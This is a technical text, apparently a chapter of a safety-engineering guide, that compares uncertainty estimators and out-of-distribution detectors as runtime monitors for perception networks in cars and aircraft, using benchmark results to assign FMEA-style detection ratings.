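Some errors on familiar pictures have such high confidence that no practical threshold catches them. Traub and colleagues found that the pictures behind the most confident errors of two methods on CIFAR-10 were highly ambiguous or mislabeled. One of the classifiers made 446 errors, four of which were among the most confident 27 percent of its answers. A monitor that withheld the other 73 percent would still miss those four, giving a miss rate of 0.9 percent and a D of 4. For a D of 2, the monitor would have to catch all 446 errors.

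A confident "error" may be a correct prediction scored against a wrong label, so a team should check each one before counting it. Errors are harder to find when the network has learned a labelling mistake from its training data and the test data contains the same mistake, because the wrong prediction matches the wrong label and is counted as correct.

Classes that look alike cause confident errors even when every label is correct. Suppose that of every 100 upright figures at the roadside at dusk, 99 are pedestrians and one is a cyclist whose bicycle is out of view. A well-calibrated network gives all 100 a 99 percent probability of being a pedestrian, so no confidence threshold can single out the cyclist. More pictures of the same kind won't help, but a second camera at another angle might.

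Networks can also learn a spurious cue, a feature that goes along with a class in the training pictures without being part of it. If nearly all the cyclists in those pictures wear helmets and hardly any pedestrians do, a helmet may be enough for the network to label a picture "bicycle". It will then mislabel construction workers with high confidence, because the cue is strong. Test pictures from the same collection will contain very few construction workers, so these errors will barely affect the measured miss rate. A team that suspects such a cue can collect pictures in which the cue points to the wrong class and give them their own worksheet row.

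## Corrupted images: comparing uncertainty estimates as inputs change

The images that reach a car's neural network don't always resemble its training images. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list examples such as a blurred camera, a worn sensor mounting that vibrates, and more rain or fog than the designers expected. The input changes but the correct label doesn't, which statisticians call covariate shift.

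Softmax confidence comes from one trained network, but many other settings of its weights, the numbers it learned, might fit the training pictures just as well. If those alternatives would label a foggy picture differently, the training data aren't enough to determine what it shows. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the picture itself, such as a half-hidden figure that could be walking or cycling. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty should rise as pictures become less like the training set, so it might flag errors that softmax confidence misses.

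### How the estimators work

Monte Carlo dropout averages a network's output over repeated runs with random connections switched off. A deep ensemble trains several copies of a network from different random starting weights and averages their probabilities. Training pushes the copies to agree on the training pictures but not on other pictures.

Bayesian methods estimate a probability distribution over a network's weights, given the training data. Nobody can calculate this distribution exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it. The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the weights of a finished network. The curve is narrow where a small change in the weights would make the network fit the training data much worse, and wide where it would hardly matter. SWAG fits the curve to snapshots of the weights saved during training, and stochastic variational inference learns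 a mean and a spread for each weight from the start. In all three methods, the software then draws several sets of weights from the curve and averages their predictions.

Distance-aware networks need only one run per picture to measure how far its internal features are from those of the training pictures. Some designs, such as SNGP and DDU, also limit how much each layer can distort distances, because the measurement is useless if very different pictures end up with the same features.

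Evidential networks also need one run. They output a positive number for each class that works like a count of evidence. Counts of 5 for pedestrian and 5 for bicycle give each class a probability of 50 percent, as do counts of 500 and 500, but the larger counts should mean the network has much more evidence for an even split.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) includes a table of the computing resources that several methods require. In the table, k is the number of runs or copies.

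| Method | Computing per picture | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 1 run | 1 network |
| Monte Carlo dropout | k runs | 1 network |
| Deep ensemble | k runs | k networks |
| Variational inference | k runs | 2 networks |
| Dropout in the last layer only | 1 run, plus k − 1 passes through the last layer | 1 network |

Ovadia and colleagues used 128 dropout runs per photograph and ten ensemble members, although most of the ensemble's benefit came from the first five members. If one run takes 5 milliseconds, 128 runs in a row take 0.64 seconds. That is too slow for the earlier example, in which a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead and the brakes must act within about 0.4 seconds. Running five ensemble members in a row takes 0.025 seconds. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a software library, also includes a less demanding kind of ensemble that packs four subnetworks into one network with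 a modest increase in memory.

### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

Methods that produce several predictions allow a standard calculation based on entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

A certain answer has an entropy of 0, and an even choice between two classes has an entropy of 1. The split is

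entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information

The average entropy is meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information is the remainder, which measures how much the predictions disagree. The table shows both calculations for two ensemble members choosing between pedestrian and bicycle.

| Member 1 (pedestrian / bicycle) | Member 2 (pedestrian / bicycle) | Total | Average entropy | Mutual information |
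|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90% / 10% | 10% / 90% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 99% / 1% | 99% / 1% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The average prediction is 50/50 in the top two rows, but the members disagree only in the second row. If the picture in the bottom row shows a cyclist, both members make the same confident error, and no threshold on any of the three quantities is likely to detect it.

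Mutual information can also be zero when the members have learned nothing useful about a picture and all predict 50/50. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists this among the known objections to using mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which should be highest under complete ignorance.

### The 2019 comparison

Until 2019, nobody had thoroughly compared these methods on inputs that change gradually. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then corrupted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity, which gave 80 versions of each test set. They also tested the methods on rotated digits, newsgroup posts, advertising clicks and bacterial DNA.

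The comparison measured accuracy, expected calibration error and the Brier score. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label, and it penalises uninformative answers as well as badly calibrated ones.

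The table gives calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. A quarter of the 80 versions had an error below the first figure, and a quarter above the last. Calibration generally got worse as corruption increased, so the columns run roughly from light to heavy corruption.

| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% |
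| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.1% | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% |
| Dropout in the last layer only | 6.9% | 13.6% | 29.2% |

Temperature scaling did better than the ensemble at the lower quartile and much worse at the upper one. On ImageNet, the upper quartile was 5.3 percent for the ensemble, 12.9 percent for temperature scaling and 16.4 percent for plain softmax. So a team that chose its method by calibration on familiar pictures could easily pick the wrong one for foggy pictures.

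Ensembles did best on most tests, but every method got worse as the inputs shifted further from the training data. On the advertising data, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no scaling at all. Variational inference did best on the digits but was hard to get working on ImageNet. When the DNA test included bacteria absent from the training data, even the best method was right on less than 65 percent of the answers it gave with at least 90 percent confidence.

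*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports that a CIFAR-10 network with Monte Carlo dropout classified 93.6 percent of clean images correctly, but only 57.8 percent at corruption level 5, the most severe. Its calibration error rose from 2.1 to 25.1 percent. If the network was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence fell only from about 96 to 83 percent.

### Do ensembles add more than size?

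Ovadia and colleagues tested whether an ensemble of ten networks does better than a single network because it has ten times as many weights. They doubled the number of filters in a single network and found no improvement under medium or heavy corruption.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) came to a different conclusion in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, which compared ensembles with single networks that performed equally well on familiar pictures. A single wider network and an ensemble of four small ones performed almost equally well on both CIFAR-10 and a newly collected version of it. More generally, performance on familiar pictures predicted performance on shifted ones in the same way for ensembles and single networks.

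They also split an ensemble's uncertainty into disagreement among its members and the members' average uncertainty. Disagreement was higher on shifted pictures, as expected. But among pictures with equal average uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same for familiar and shifted ones. Measuring disagreement therefore helped little in detecting shift once the average uncertainty was known.

The two results are probably compatible, since doubling the filters may not have made the single network as accurate as the ensemble. Abe and colleagues agree that an ensemble performs better than its members. Part of that gain belongs in the occurrence rating, so a team should lower D only if the ensemble also catches a larger share of the remaining errors.

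### Evidence that doesn't grow with the data

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, question whether evidential networks measure epistemic uncertainty at all. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the training set grows. They proved that a common form of evidential training instead pushes the network's counts towards a fixed target:

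target count for a class = starting count + (1/λ) × true probability of the class

The formula doesn't include the number of training pictures, and the engineer chooses λ. With a starting count of 1, a λ of 0.01 and true probabilities of 90, 5 and 5 percent, the targets are 91, 6 and 6, whether there are a thousand training pictures or a million. When Shen and colleagues trained such networks on data sets of different sizes, accuracy rose with more data but the estimated epistemic uncertainty hardly changed.

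They conclude that evidential networks work as detectors of unusual inputs, with high total counts for familiar pictures and low ones for others. Such a detector could still make a good monitor. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found that two evidential methods ranked errors on ImageNet better than the other methods. But both were also less accurate, and their advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues required all the methods to have similar accuracy.

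Evidential networks are also poor at detecting light corruption. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) reports how well several scores separate clean from corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, measured by precision averaged over thresholds. With equal numbers of each, guessing would score about 50. The original evidential method scored 54.8 at corruption level 1 and 70.2 at level 5, worse than plain softmax at 56.4 and 75.0. The newest method in the comparison scored 58.8 and 79.7, so even it was little better than guessing at level 1. *GEM-FI* (2026) explains that a mildly corrupted picture can still yield enough evidence for a class to keep the network confident.

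Shen and colleagues suggest training several networks on random parts of the data and then training one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The evidential network's uncertainty then depends on the amount of data again, and the network still needs only one run per picture, but training takes more computation.

### Two kinds of uncertainty that rise together

If the entropy split worked as intended, a picture could score high on one part and low on the other. Mucsányi and colleagues calculated both parts for 12 methods on ImageNet, and the rank correlation between them was at least 0.78 for every method. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous pictures are also rarer in ImageNet's training set, but they estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

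They got a much lower correlation, 0.15, by pairing the softmax baseline with a separate score, the Mahalanobis distance from the training features. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one set of weights in the network to predict the network's errors and another to predict disagreement among human labellers. This greatly reduced the correlation on five data sets. According to *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), measured epistemic uncertainty can fall as networks grow, even if the training data are still limited or the inputs have shifted.

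A detection rating doesn't require separating the two kinds of uncertainty, since either can cause an error. Shen and colleagues used total uncertainty when they tested how well scores catch errors. Separating the two would help more with choosing between remedies, such as more training pictures or a second sensor.

### The ranking in 2025 and 2026

Ensembles still lead on calibration. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* found them best for accuracy, calibration and recognising unfamiliar pictures, ahead of dropout and a kind of ensemble that needs less computation. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, agrees that they degrade most gradually but recommends comparing methods using equal amounts of computation. Bayesian methods have also become easier to scale. *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*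 (2026) fitted a bell curve to the roughly 305 million weights of a vision transformer, and reports better results than dropout or the Laplace approximation.

The lead is much less clear for catching errors. Most of the methods that Mucsányi and colleagues tested had an AUROC within 0.014 of plain softmax on clean ImageNet pictures. *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) tested networks that label each pixel of a driving scene, and measured the share of wrongly labelled pixels that a score marks as uncertain. Ensembles were often better calibrated under corruption, but a mixture of experts, which combines several specialised subnetworks, marked a larger share of the wrong pixels as uncertain and did better on related measures.

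Results for object detectors depend on the detector's design. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) took detectors trained on photographs and tested them on other kinds of image, including tattoos. On the tattoos, Faster R-CNN's detection score fell by about 76 percent and its average entropy nearly doubled, from 0.80 to 1.57. RT-DETRx's score fell by 69 percent, but its entropy hardly changed. An entropy threshold would probably raise many more alarms for Faster R-CNN but few more for RT-DETRx.

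The differences between methods may also disappear under severe shift. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) compared 12 methods that predict a range for a number, using data such as winter readings from air-quality sensors. On familiar data, the conformal methods' ranges contained the true value at least 94.6 percent of the time. Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always gave a range averaged between 40 and 75 percent, and no method was consistently better. Improvements on familiar data had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvements under hard shift.

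### A threshold set on clean pictures

Calibration and the ranking of errors can worsen separately. Mucsányi and colleagues found that on ImageNet, AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones stayed almost constant as corruption increased, although accuracy fell from about 79 percent to less than 25 percent at level 5. On CIFAR-10, AUROC fell along with accuracy. They consider uncertainty estimates on ImageNet robust and suggest that its much greater variety of pictures may explain the difference from CIFAR-10.

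The miss rate can change even when AUROC stays constant, because the scores can move relative to the threshold. The next table uses the dropout network's error rates of 64 wrong answers per 1,000 clean pictures and 422 per 1,000 at corruption level 5. The miss rates and false-alarm rates are illustrative, and D follows the radiotherapy scale.

| Pictures and confidence scores | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Errors missed per 1,000 pictures | D |
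|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20% | 10% | 13 | 9 |
| Corrupted, scores of right and wrong answers unchanged | 20% | 10% | 84 | 9 |
| Corrupted, all scores higher, same ranking | 50% | 2% | 211 | 10 |
| Corrupted, all scores lower, same ranking | 2% | 70% | 8 | 5 |
| Corrupted, ranking worse | 40% | 25% | 169 | 10 |

If the scores of right and wrong answers stay the same, D stays at 9, but calibration gets much worse. About 1.5 percent of accepted answers are wrong on clean pictures and about 14 percent on corrupted ones. Occurrence (O) stays at 10, because the network's error rate is already high enough for that rating on clean pictures. The risk priority number therefore stays the same while missed errors increase more than sixfold. The team should record missed errors per 1,000 pictures beside the ratings.

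If all the scores move together, a new threshold can restore the old balance between misses and false alarms. It can't if the ranking has got worse, because catching more errors then means flagging more correct answers than before. ImageNet's constant AUROC is consistent with any of the three corrupted rows in which the ranking is preserved, and those rows have ratings from 5 to 10.

Conformal thresholds have the same weakness. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) set a threshold on clean ImageNet images so that 90 percent of prediction sets would contain the correct label. The share of sets containing it fell steadily below 90 percent as corruption increased. Methods that allow for distribution shift in advance held up better, but they also got worse.

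One remedy is to give more weight to calibration pictures that resemble those met in use. If fog makes up 1 percent of the calibration pictures and 20 percent of driving, each foggy picture counts 20 times. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) states that a guarantee of this kind must assume that labels depend on inputs in the same way as before and that there is a limit to how much more common any kind of input can become. Reweighting cannot correct for fog if the calibration set contains no foggy pictures. It can also leave a system that seldom answers. In the regression benchmark, a weighted method stayed close to its target on the cases it answered but declined to answer 85 percent of cases under hard shift.

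### The rating at each level of corruption

On clean images, the CIFAR-10 monitor has a miss rate of 11 percent and a rating of 8. A miss rate of 16 percent would be enough to raise the rating to 9.

Under light corruption, the clean rating is a reasonable first guess for a network trained on data as varied as ImageNet, because the ranking of errors holds up there. For a network trained on a small dataset such as CIFAR-10, a 9 or 10 is safer until the team has done a count. Under heavy corruption, a threshold set on clean images should be rated 10 for either network unless a count at that level supports a better rating. This applies to every estimator, including ensembles, which stay calibrated longest as corruption increases.

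Errors are easier to collect as corruption increases. The dropout network needs about 4,700 clean pictures to produce 299 errors, but only about 710 pictures at corruption level 5. The team should use different pictures throughout, since 16 corrupted copies of one photograph don't give 16 independent errors. It should also test on real fog, because a software filter may not cause the same mistakes.

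Separate ratings for light and heavy corruption are useful only if the car can detect which one applies. This is hard at intermediate levels. On ImageNet, corruption level 2 lowers accuracy by 27 percent, yet DDU separated these images from clean ones with an AUROC of only 0.675. The Mahalanobis method did best, but Mucsányi and colleagues had tuned it on the same corruptions at level 2, and its advantage disappeared at level 3.

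Judging many pictures together should be easier than judging them one at a time. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* describes a traffic-sign monitor that compares batches of 50 pictures with the training data. Its designers blurred some of the calibration pictures, added fog to others and did both to the rest. They then fitted a curve that estimates the network's error rate from the distance between a batch and the training data. Such a monitor can't identify which label in a batch is wrong, but it could trigger a stricter threshold or make the car slow down. At ten frames a second, a batch takes five seconds to fill. That is fast enough for fog that thickens over several minutes, but too slow if mud hits the lens just before a pedestrian steps out.

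## Unfamiliar objects: benchmark tests of out-of-distribution detectors

If a network has classes only for cars, bicycles and pedestrians, any label it gives a horse on the road will be wrong. Fog is a different problem, because a cyclist in fog still has a correct label, which a network that handles fog well can give. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a monitor that flags inputs unlike the training data, and engineers hope it will flag the horse. In a worksheet row for objects outside the network's classes, the miss rate is the share of those objects that the detector accepts.

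### Four families of detector

Some detectors use the network's logits. One of them is the energy score, which, as Hodge and colleagues explain, comes from the denominator of the softmax formula:

energy(x) = −log(exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) + … + exp(aₙ))

Unlike softmax, the energy changes when every logit rises by the same amount. It is −2.4 for logits of 2, 1 and 0, and −10.4 for logits of 10, 9 and 8. Familiar pictures tend to produce larger logits and therefore lower energies, so the detector flags any picture whose energy is above a threshold.

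Feature-distance detectors work one step earlier, on the list of numbers z from which the network calculates its logits. The Mahalanobis detector records the mean μₖ of these features for each class k in the training data. It also records their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around those means. The score is the distance to the closest class:

distance(x) = min over classes k of (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

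If two features are independent and have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a picture 5 units from the mean on the first feature scores 25. The same gap on the second feature scores only 0.25, because familiar pictures often vary that much on it. A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from z to, say, the tenth-closest training picture, so the car has to store features from the training set.

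A third family uses a separate model of what familiar pictures look like. One version trains a network to compress a picture with a function h and rebuild it with a function g, and uses the squared error as the score:

error(x) = ‖x − g(h(x))‖²

A network that has learned to reconstruct only pictures of traffic should reconstruct a picture of a horse badly. Another type of detector estimates the probability density p(x) of familiar pictures and flags any picture whose −log p(x) is high.

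The fourth approach, outlier exposure, trains the classifier itself on examples of unfamiliar pictures:

loss = cross-entropy on familiar pictures + α × cross-entropy on outliers, with equal probabilities as the target

With three classes, the target for each outlier is one third per class. The engineer chooses α, which sets how much the outliers count.

### The OpenOOD benchmark

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods on the same data. It used four sets of familiar pictures (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet) and paired each with near-OOD and far-OOD pictures. Near-OOD pictures resemble the familiar ones. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD pictures include the everyday objects of CIFAR-100, and the far-OOD pictures show digits, house numbers, textures and scenery.

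Because ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied, Zhang and colleagues couldn't easily say which other subjects were near them. They sorted the image collections by how well detectors did on each. SSB-hard and NINCO became near-OOD, while iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O became far-OOD. Near-OOD pictures are therefore harder to detect on this benchmark partly by definition.

The table gives AUROC on ImageNet with ResNet-50 as the classifier.

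| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax output | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ASH (energy after trimming the features) | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| ASH, with altered copies of the training pictures | 0.82 | 0.96 |

The near-OOD score in the last row was the best on ImageNet at the time, but no method scored best on all four benchmarks. Outlier exposure had the best near-OOD score on CIFAR-100, 0.88, because its training outliers resembled one of the test collections. It scored 0.81 on far-OOD images, below several methods that used no outliers.

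Scores have since risen a lot. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, the most accurate classifier in their study. The best reached 0.967 on NINCO, 0.927 on SSB-hard and 0.988 on OpenImage-O. The SSB-hard score may be inflated because its pictures come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that was also part of EVA02-L's training, so the network may have learned some of these "unfamiliar" objects by name. Hodge and colleagues warn of this kind of leakage in large pretrained models generally. The gap between near and far tests also remains. A detector described in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which compares pictures with text labels, scored 0.97 on Textures but only 0.84 on NINCO.

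### Two meanings of one error rate

Besides AUROC, most studies report the false positive rate at a 95 percent true positive rate, or FPR@95. Its meaning depends on which pictures count as positive.

Rozumnyi and colleagues count familiar pictures as positive and set the threshold so that 95 percent of them pass. FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar pictures that also pass, which is the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

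Zhang and colleagues count unfamiliar pictures as positive. They set each detector's threshold to catch 95 percent of these, so every detector misses 5 percent. FPR@95 is the false-alarm rate at that threshold, meaning the share of familiar pictures that the detector flags by mistake.

Confusing a miss rate with a false-alarm rate can change a rating completely. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives its own method an FPR@95 of 41.9 percent on NINCO. That would mean a D of 10 on the radiotherapy scale if it were a miss rate, but as a false-alarm rate it would go with a D of 6 and a car that reacts to two in five familiar pictures. Other figures sometimes help show which rate is meant. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists an FPR@95 of 38.4 percent for energy on far-OOD pictures, and its AUROC matches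 Zhang and colleagues' to four digits, so the 38.4 percent is probably a false-alarm rate too.

Rozumnyi and colleagues' results can be converted directly. Every row below uses the EVA02-L classifier and the Mahalanobis++ detector, which rescales the feature vectors to equal length before measuring the distance.

| Unfamiliar pictures | OpenOOD group | Miss rate | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | Far | 5.8% | 7 |
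| NINCO | Near | 16.9% | 9 |
| Textures | Far | 21.2% | 10 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Not included | 65.0% | 10 |

The far-OOD result on OpenImage-O is rated 7 and the near-OOD result on NINCO is rated 9. Both ratings are somewhat optimistic, because Mahalanobis++ was chosen for the table for doing best of the 21 detectors on these same pictures. Textures has a worse rating than NINCO even though it is in the far group. Part of the reason may be that some pictures in the older collections show ImageNet classes, and a detector that correctly accepts them is counted as having missed them.

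A false-alarm rate of 5 percent is also high for a car, and lowering it makes a detector miss more unfamiliar objects. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a benchmark with 3.1 million images, tested a detector called GRAM on near-OOD pictures. Limiting one of the two error rates to 1 percent instead of 5 raised the other from 36 to 55 percent.

The pictures in the last row of the table come from ImageNet itself. An earlier project had rechecked the labels of all 50,000 validation pictures and left 2,597 without a class. Rozumnyi and colleagues' annotators identified 655 of these as objects that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. One is a Denison barb, a small striped fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. These cases are unusually hard, since the people who built ImageNet had mislabelled every one. But they look like ordinary ImageNet pictures in style and quality, so a detector can't pass the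 test by detecting that the photographs come from a different source.

### Why a likely picture can be unfamiliar

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, recount that several teams, including Nalisnick and colleagues in 2019, found generative models that gave unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones. These findings conflict with the reason density models seem the most principled choice, which is that p(x) should be low for anything unlike the training data.

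One reason is that the most likely point need not be typical. If a picture consists of 1,000 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, the most likely picture is all zeros. Its density is about e⁵⁰⁰ times that of a typical sample, but samples practically never look like it. Similarly, a smooth, nearly featureless image can have a higher density than the busy photographs in the training set.

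Li and colleagues add that a low density doesn't show that an input came from somewhere else. By Bayes' rule, that depends on the ratio

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x)

and a model of familiar data supplies only the denominator. They give an example in which familiar values follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar values one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although the unfamiliar values are nearly all positive. Its AUROC works out at 0.86. A terrible model, centred far below zero, treats every larger value as more suspicious and scores 0.92. Li and colleagues saw the same effect with ImageNet features, where making a density model fit the familiar data less well steadily improved detection.

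The missing numerator limits what any algorithm can learn from familiar data alone, as Fang and colleagues showed in 2022. They called detection learnable if an algorithm can get as close as desired to the best possible detector given enough familiar examples, and proved that it isn't learnable in several settings, including some where familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. For example, two towns could have identical training pictures but different unfamiliar objects, with cargo tricycles in the first and horses in the second. Some cargo tricycles look just like bicycles from the front, so the best detector for the first town may have to flag some bicycle-like shapes that the best detector for the second should accept. The training pictures don't show which town the car is in. A guarantee therefore needs some assumption about the unfamiliar objects. The result doesn't rule out useful detectors,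 since Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable.

### Are detectors measuring the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues call detecting unfamiliar inputs with an ordinary classifier "fundamentally flawed". A classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. If it distinguishes cars from trucks by features that a dog shares with trucks, it can classify the dog as a truck with high confidence.

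They demonstrated this with a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. When they showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats. Logits have a further weakness because they reflect uncertainty about which label is right. A familiar ImageNet picture can cause this uncertainty if it shows two known objects. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers, detectors based on logits accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar pictures on average while accepting 95 percent of familiar ones.

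Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies:

- Adding an "other" class worked only for objects similar to the examples. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", recognised bottles and cans as "other" but had trouble with hamsters and mice.
- Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the collections but cut accuracy on altered pictures of familiar objects by more than 10 percent. In worksheet terms, a better D for the horse may come with a worse occurrence rating for the cyclist in fog.
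- Larger networks helped only slowly. To estimate the best that any feature-based detector could do, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar features. Even with the largest network, its AUROC on a hard test called ImageNet-OOD stayed below 0.95.

Li and colleagues go too far in calling the remaining error in the last test irreducible, because their reference classifier was linear and a more flexible one might separate the same features better. Rozumnyi and colleagues later reported an AUROC of 0.962 on ImageNet-OOD with EVA02-L, though these pictures also come from ImageNet-21K. One of Li and colleagues' language examples is weak too. They say detectors failed by accepting over 95 percent of sentence pairs from a second collection, but those pairs use the same three labels as the training data, so the network could have labelled many of them correctly.

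Researchers who develop these detectors have a reasonable answer to the broader charge. A smoke alarm is useful even though it doesn't measure fire directly, and a detection rating only requires counting what the monitor catches. Zhang and colleagues showed that imperfect signals can separate far-OOD pictures well from in-distribution ones, and found large pretrained models promising. Li and colleagues themselves accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps.

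Rozumnyi and colleagues provide the best evidence that the features of modern networks are good enough. They used models that match pictures with text, and gave each model a list of names for things outside ImageNet. The detector flags a picture if too little of its total similarity falls on the ImageNet names:

score(x) = similarity to familiar names / (similarity to familiar names + similarity to other names)

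The best system still missed 51 percent of the 655 hard pictures when it used about 20 related names per ImageNet class from a language model. It missed only 6 percent when Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied the correct names of the objects in the test. That lower miss rate would improve D from 10 to 7, but only for a team that already knows which objects its cars will encounter.

### Using a detector in a safety argument

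Hodge and colleagues reviewed OOD detection for safety cases, the documented arguments that a system is acceptably safe. They criticise studies that treat "unfamiliar" as meaning "unsafe". A car may handle an unfamiliar scene safely, but its safety case covers only the operational design domain, the conditions the car is meant to work in.

A detector may also react to differences that don't matter. Hodge and colleagues cite a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. Black ceilings can make its network uncertain, even though the colour has nothing to do with collisions. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted and restyled pictures of known objects to the familiar set, most detectors' AUROC on near-OOD pictures fell by more than 10 points. On the road, such a detector could miss the horse and flag ordinary cars in the rain.

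For a safety argument, Hodge and colleagues want a measurable requirement, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate, instead of "a robust OOD detector". They also want the team making the argument to define which inputs count as positive. They consider few misses more important than a high AUROC, but warn that too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it. Few studies report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer give the worst-case time, which a team needs to show that an alarm will come in time to brake.

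Detectors that use the classifier's own features or logits also depend on what the classifier has learned. If the network has never learned to tell a horse from a cyclist, the label and the detector's score can both be wrong for that reason. A separate model avoids some of this dependence but needs its own evidence that it works.

### Choosing the unfamiliar objects

Hodge and colleagues note that a detector's measured performance depends heavily on the OOD samples in the test. A larger test doesn't solve this. Rozumnyi and colleagues repeatedly drew 655 pictures at random from each of the other collections. The miss rate typically varied by less than 2 percentage points between draws from the same collection, but the spread between collections was 13 to 16 points. A team can therefore measure a miss rate precisely and still have little idea what it will be on the road.

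A detector's rating depends heavily on the mix of unfamiliar objects. If they were all like those in OpenImage-O, Mahalanobis++ would get a D of 7. If more than about 24 percent were as hard to detect as the ImageNet labelling errors and the rest were like OpenImage-O, the overall miss rate would exceed 20 percent and D would be 10. Nobody knows the real percentage, because measuring it would require a random sample of objects that nobody has thought of yet.

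A team can still split the row. Horses, mobility scooters and overturned lorries are foreseeable, so each can have its own test and rating. The row for all other unfamiliar objects should start at 10. To improve that rating, the team could freeze the detector and then have reviewers search later recordings for anything that fits none of the network's classes, whether or not the detector flagged it. Those objects would at least come from the roads where the cars drive. A D of 7 would require 29 separate encounters with none missed.

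## Runway detection: three kinds of monitor on one landing task

An OOD detector can miss the errors a network makes on ordinary inputs. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues compared OOD monitors with two other kinds on one task, landing an aircraft by camera. A neural network draws a box around the runway in each image, and other software uses the box to calculate the aircraft's position.

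### What each monitor checks

An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the aircraft is flying in the conditions that engineers designed the network for. Suppose the design allows the aircraft to roll up to 10 degrees to either side, and the camera takes an image at 15 degrees. The monitor rejects the image even if the runway is clearly visible, because it relies on a separate roll sensor.

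An OOD monitor, as Dario and colleagues define it, examines the image but not the network. If the aircraft is within all its limits but the lens has misted over, the image has far fewer sharp edges than the training images, and the monitor rejects it.

An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks for signs that the network has made an error. For example, the network might draw its box around a straight road beside the runway, even though the image is sharp and the aircraft is within its limits. Nothing in this image would trigger the other two monitors. An OMS monitor might reject it if the network's internal features for this box differ from those for correct boxes.

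These definitions are narrower than usual. The energy and Mahalanobis detectors use the network's own logits or features, so Dario and colleagues would class them as OMS monitors. They reason that an odd internal signal can come from a strange image or from the network misreading a normal one, and you can't tell which from the signal alone.

### Why unfamiliar inputs are a poor guide to errors

The idea of a model's scope, the set of inputs it gets right, comes from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* by Guerin and colleagues. They argue that researchers use OOD detection as a stand-in for error detection, although a network can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one.

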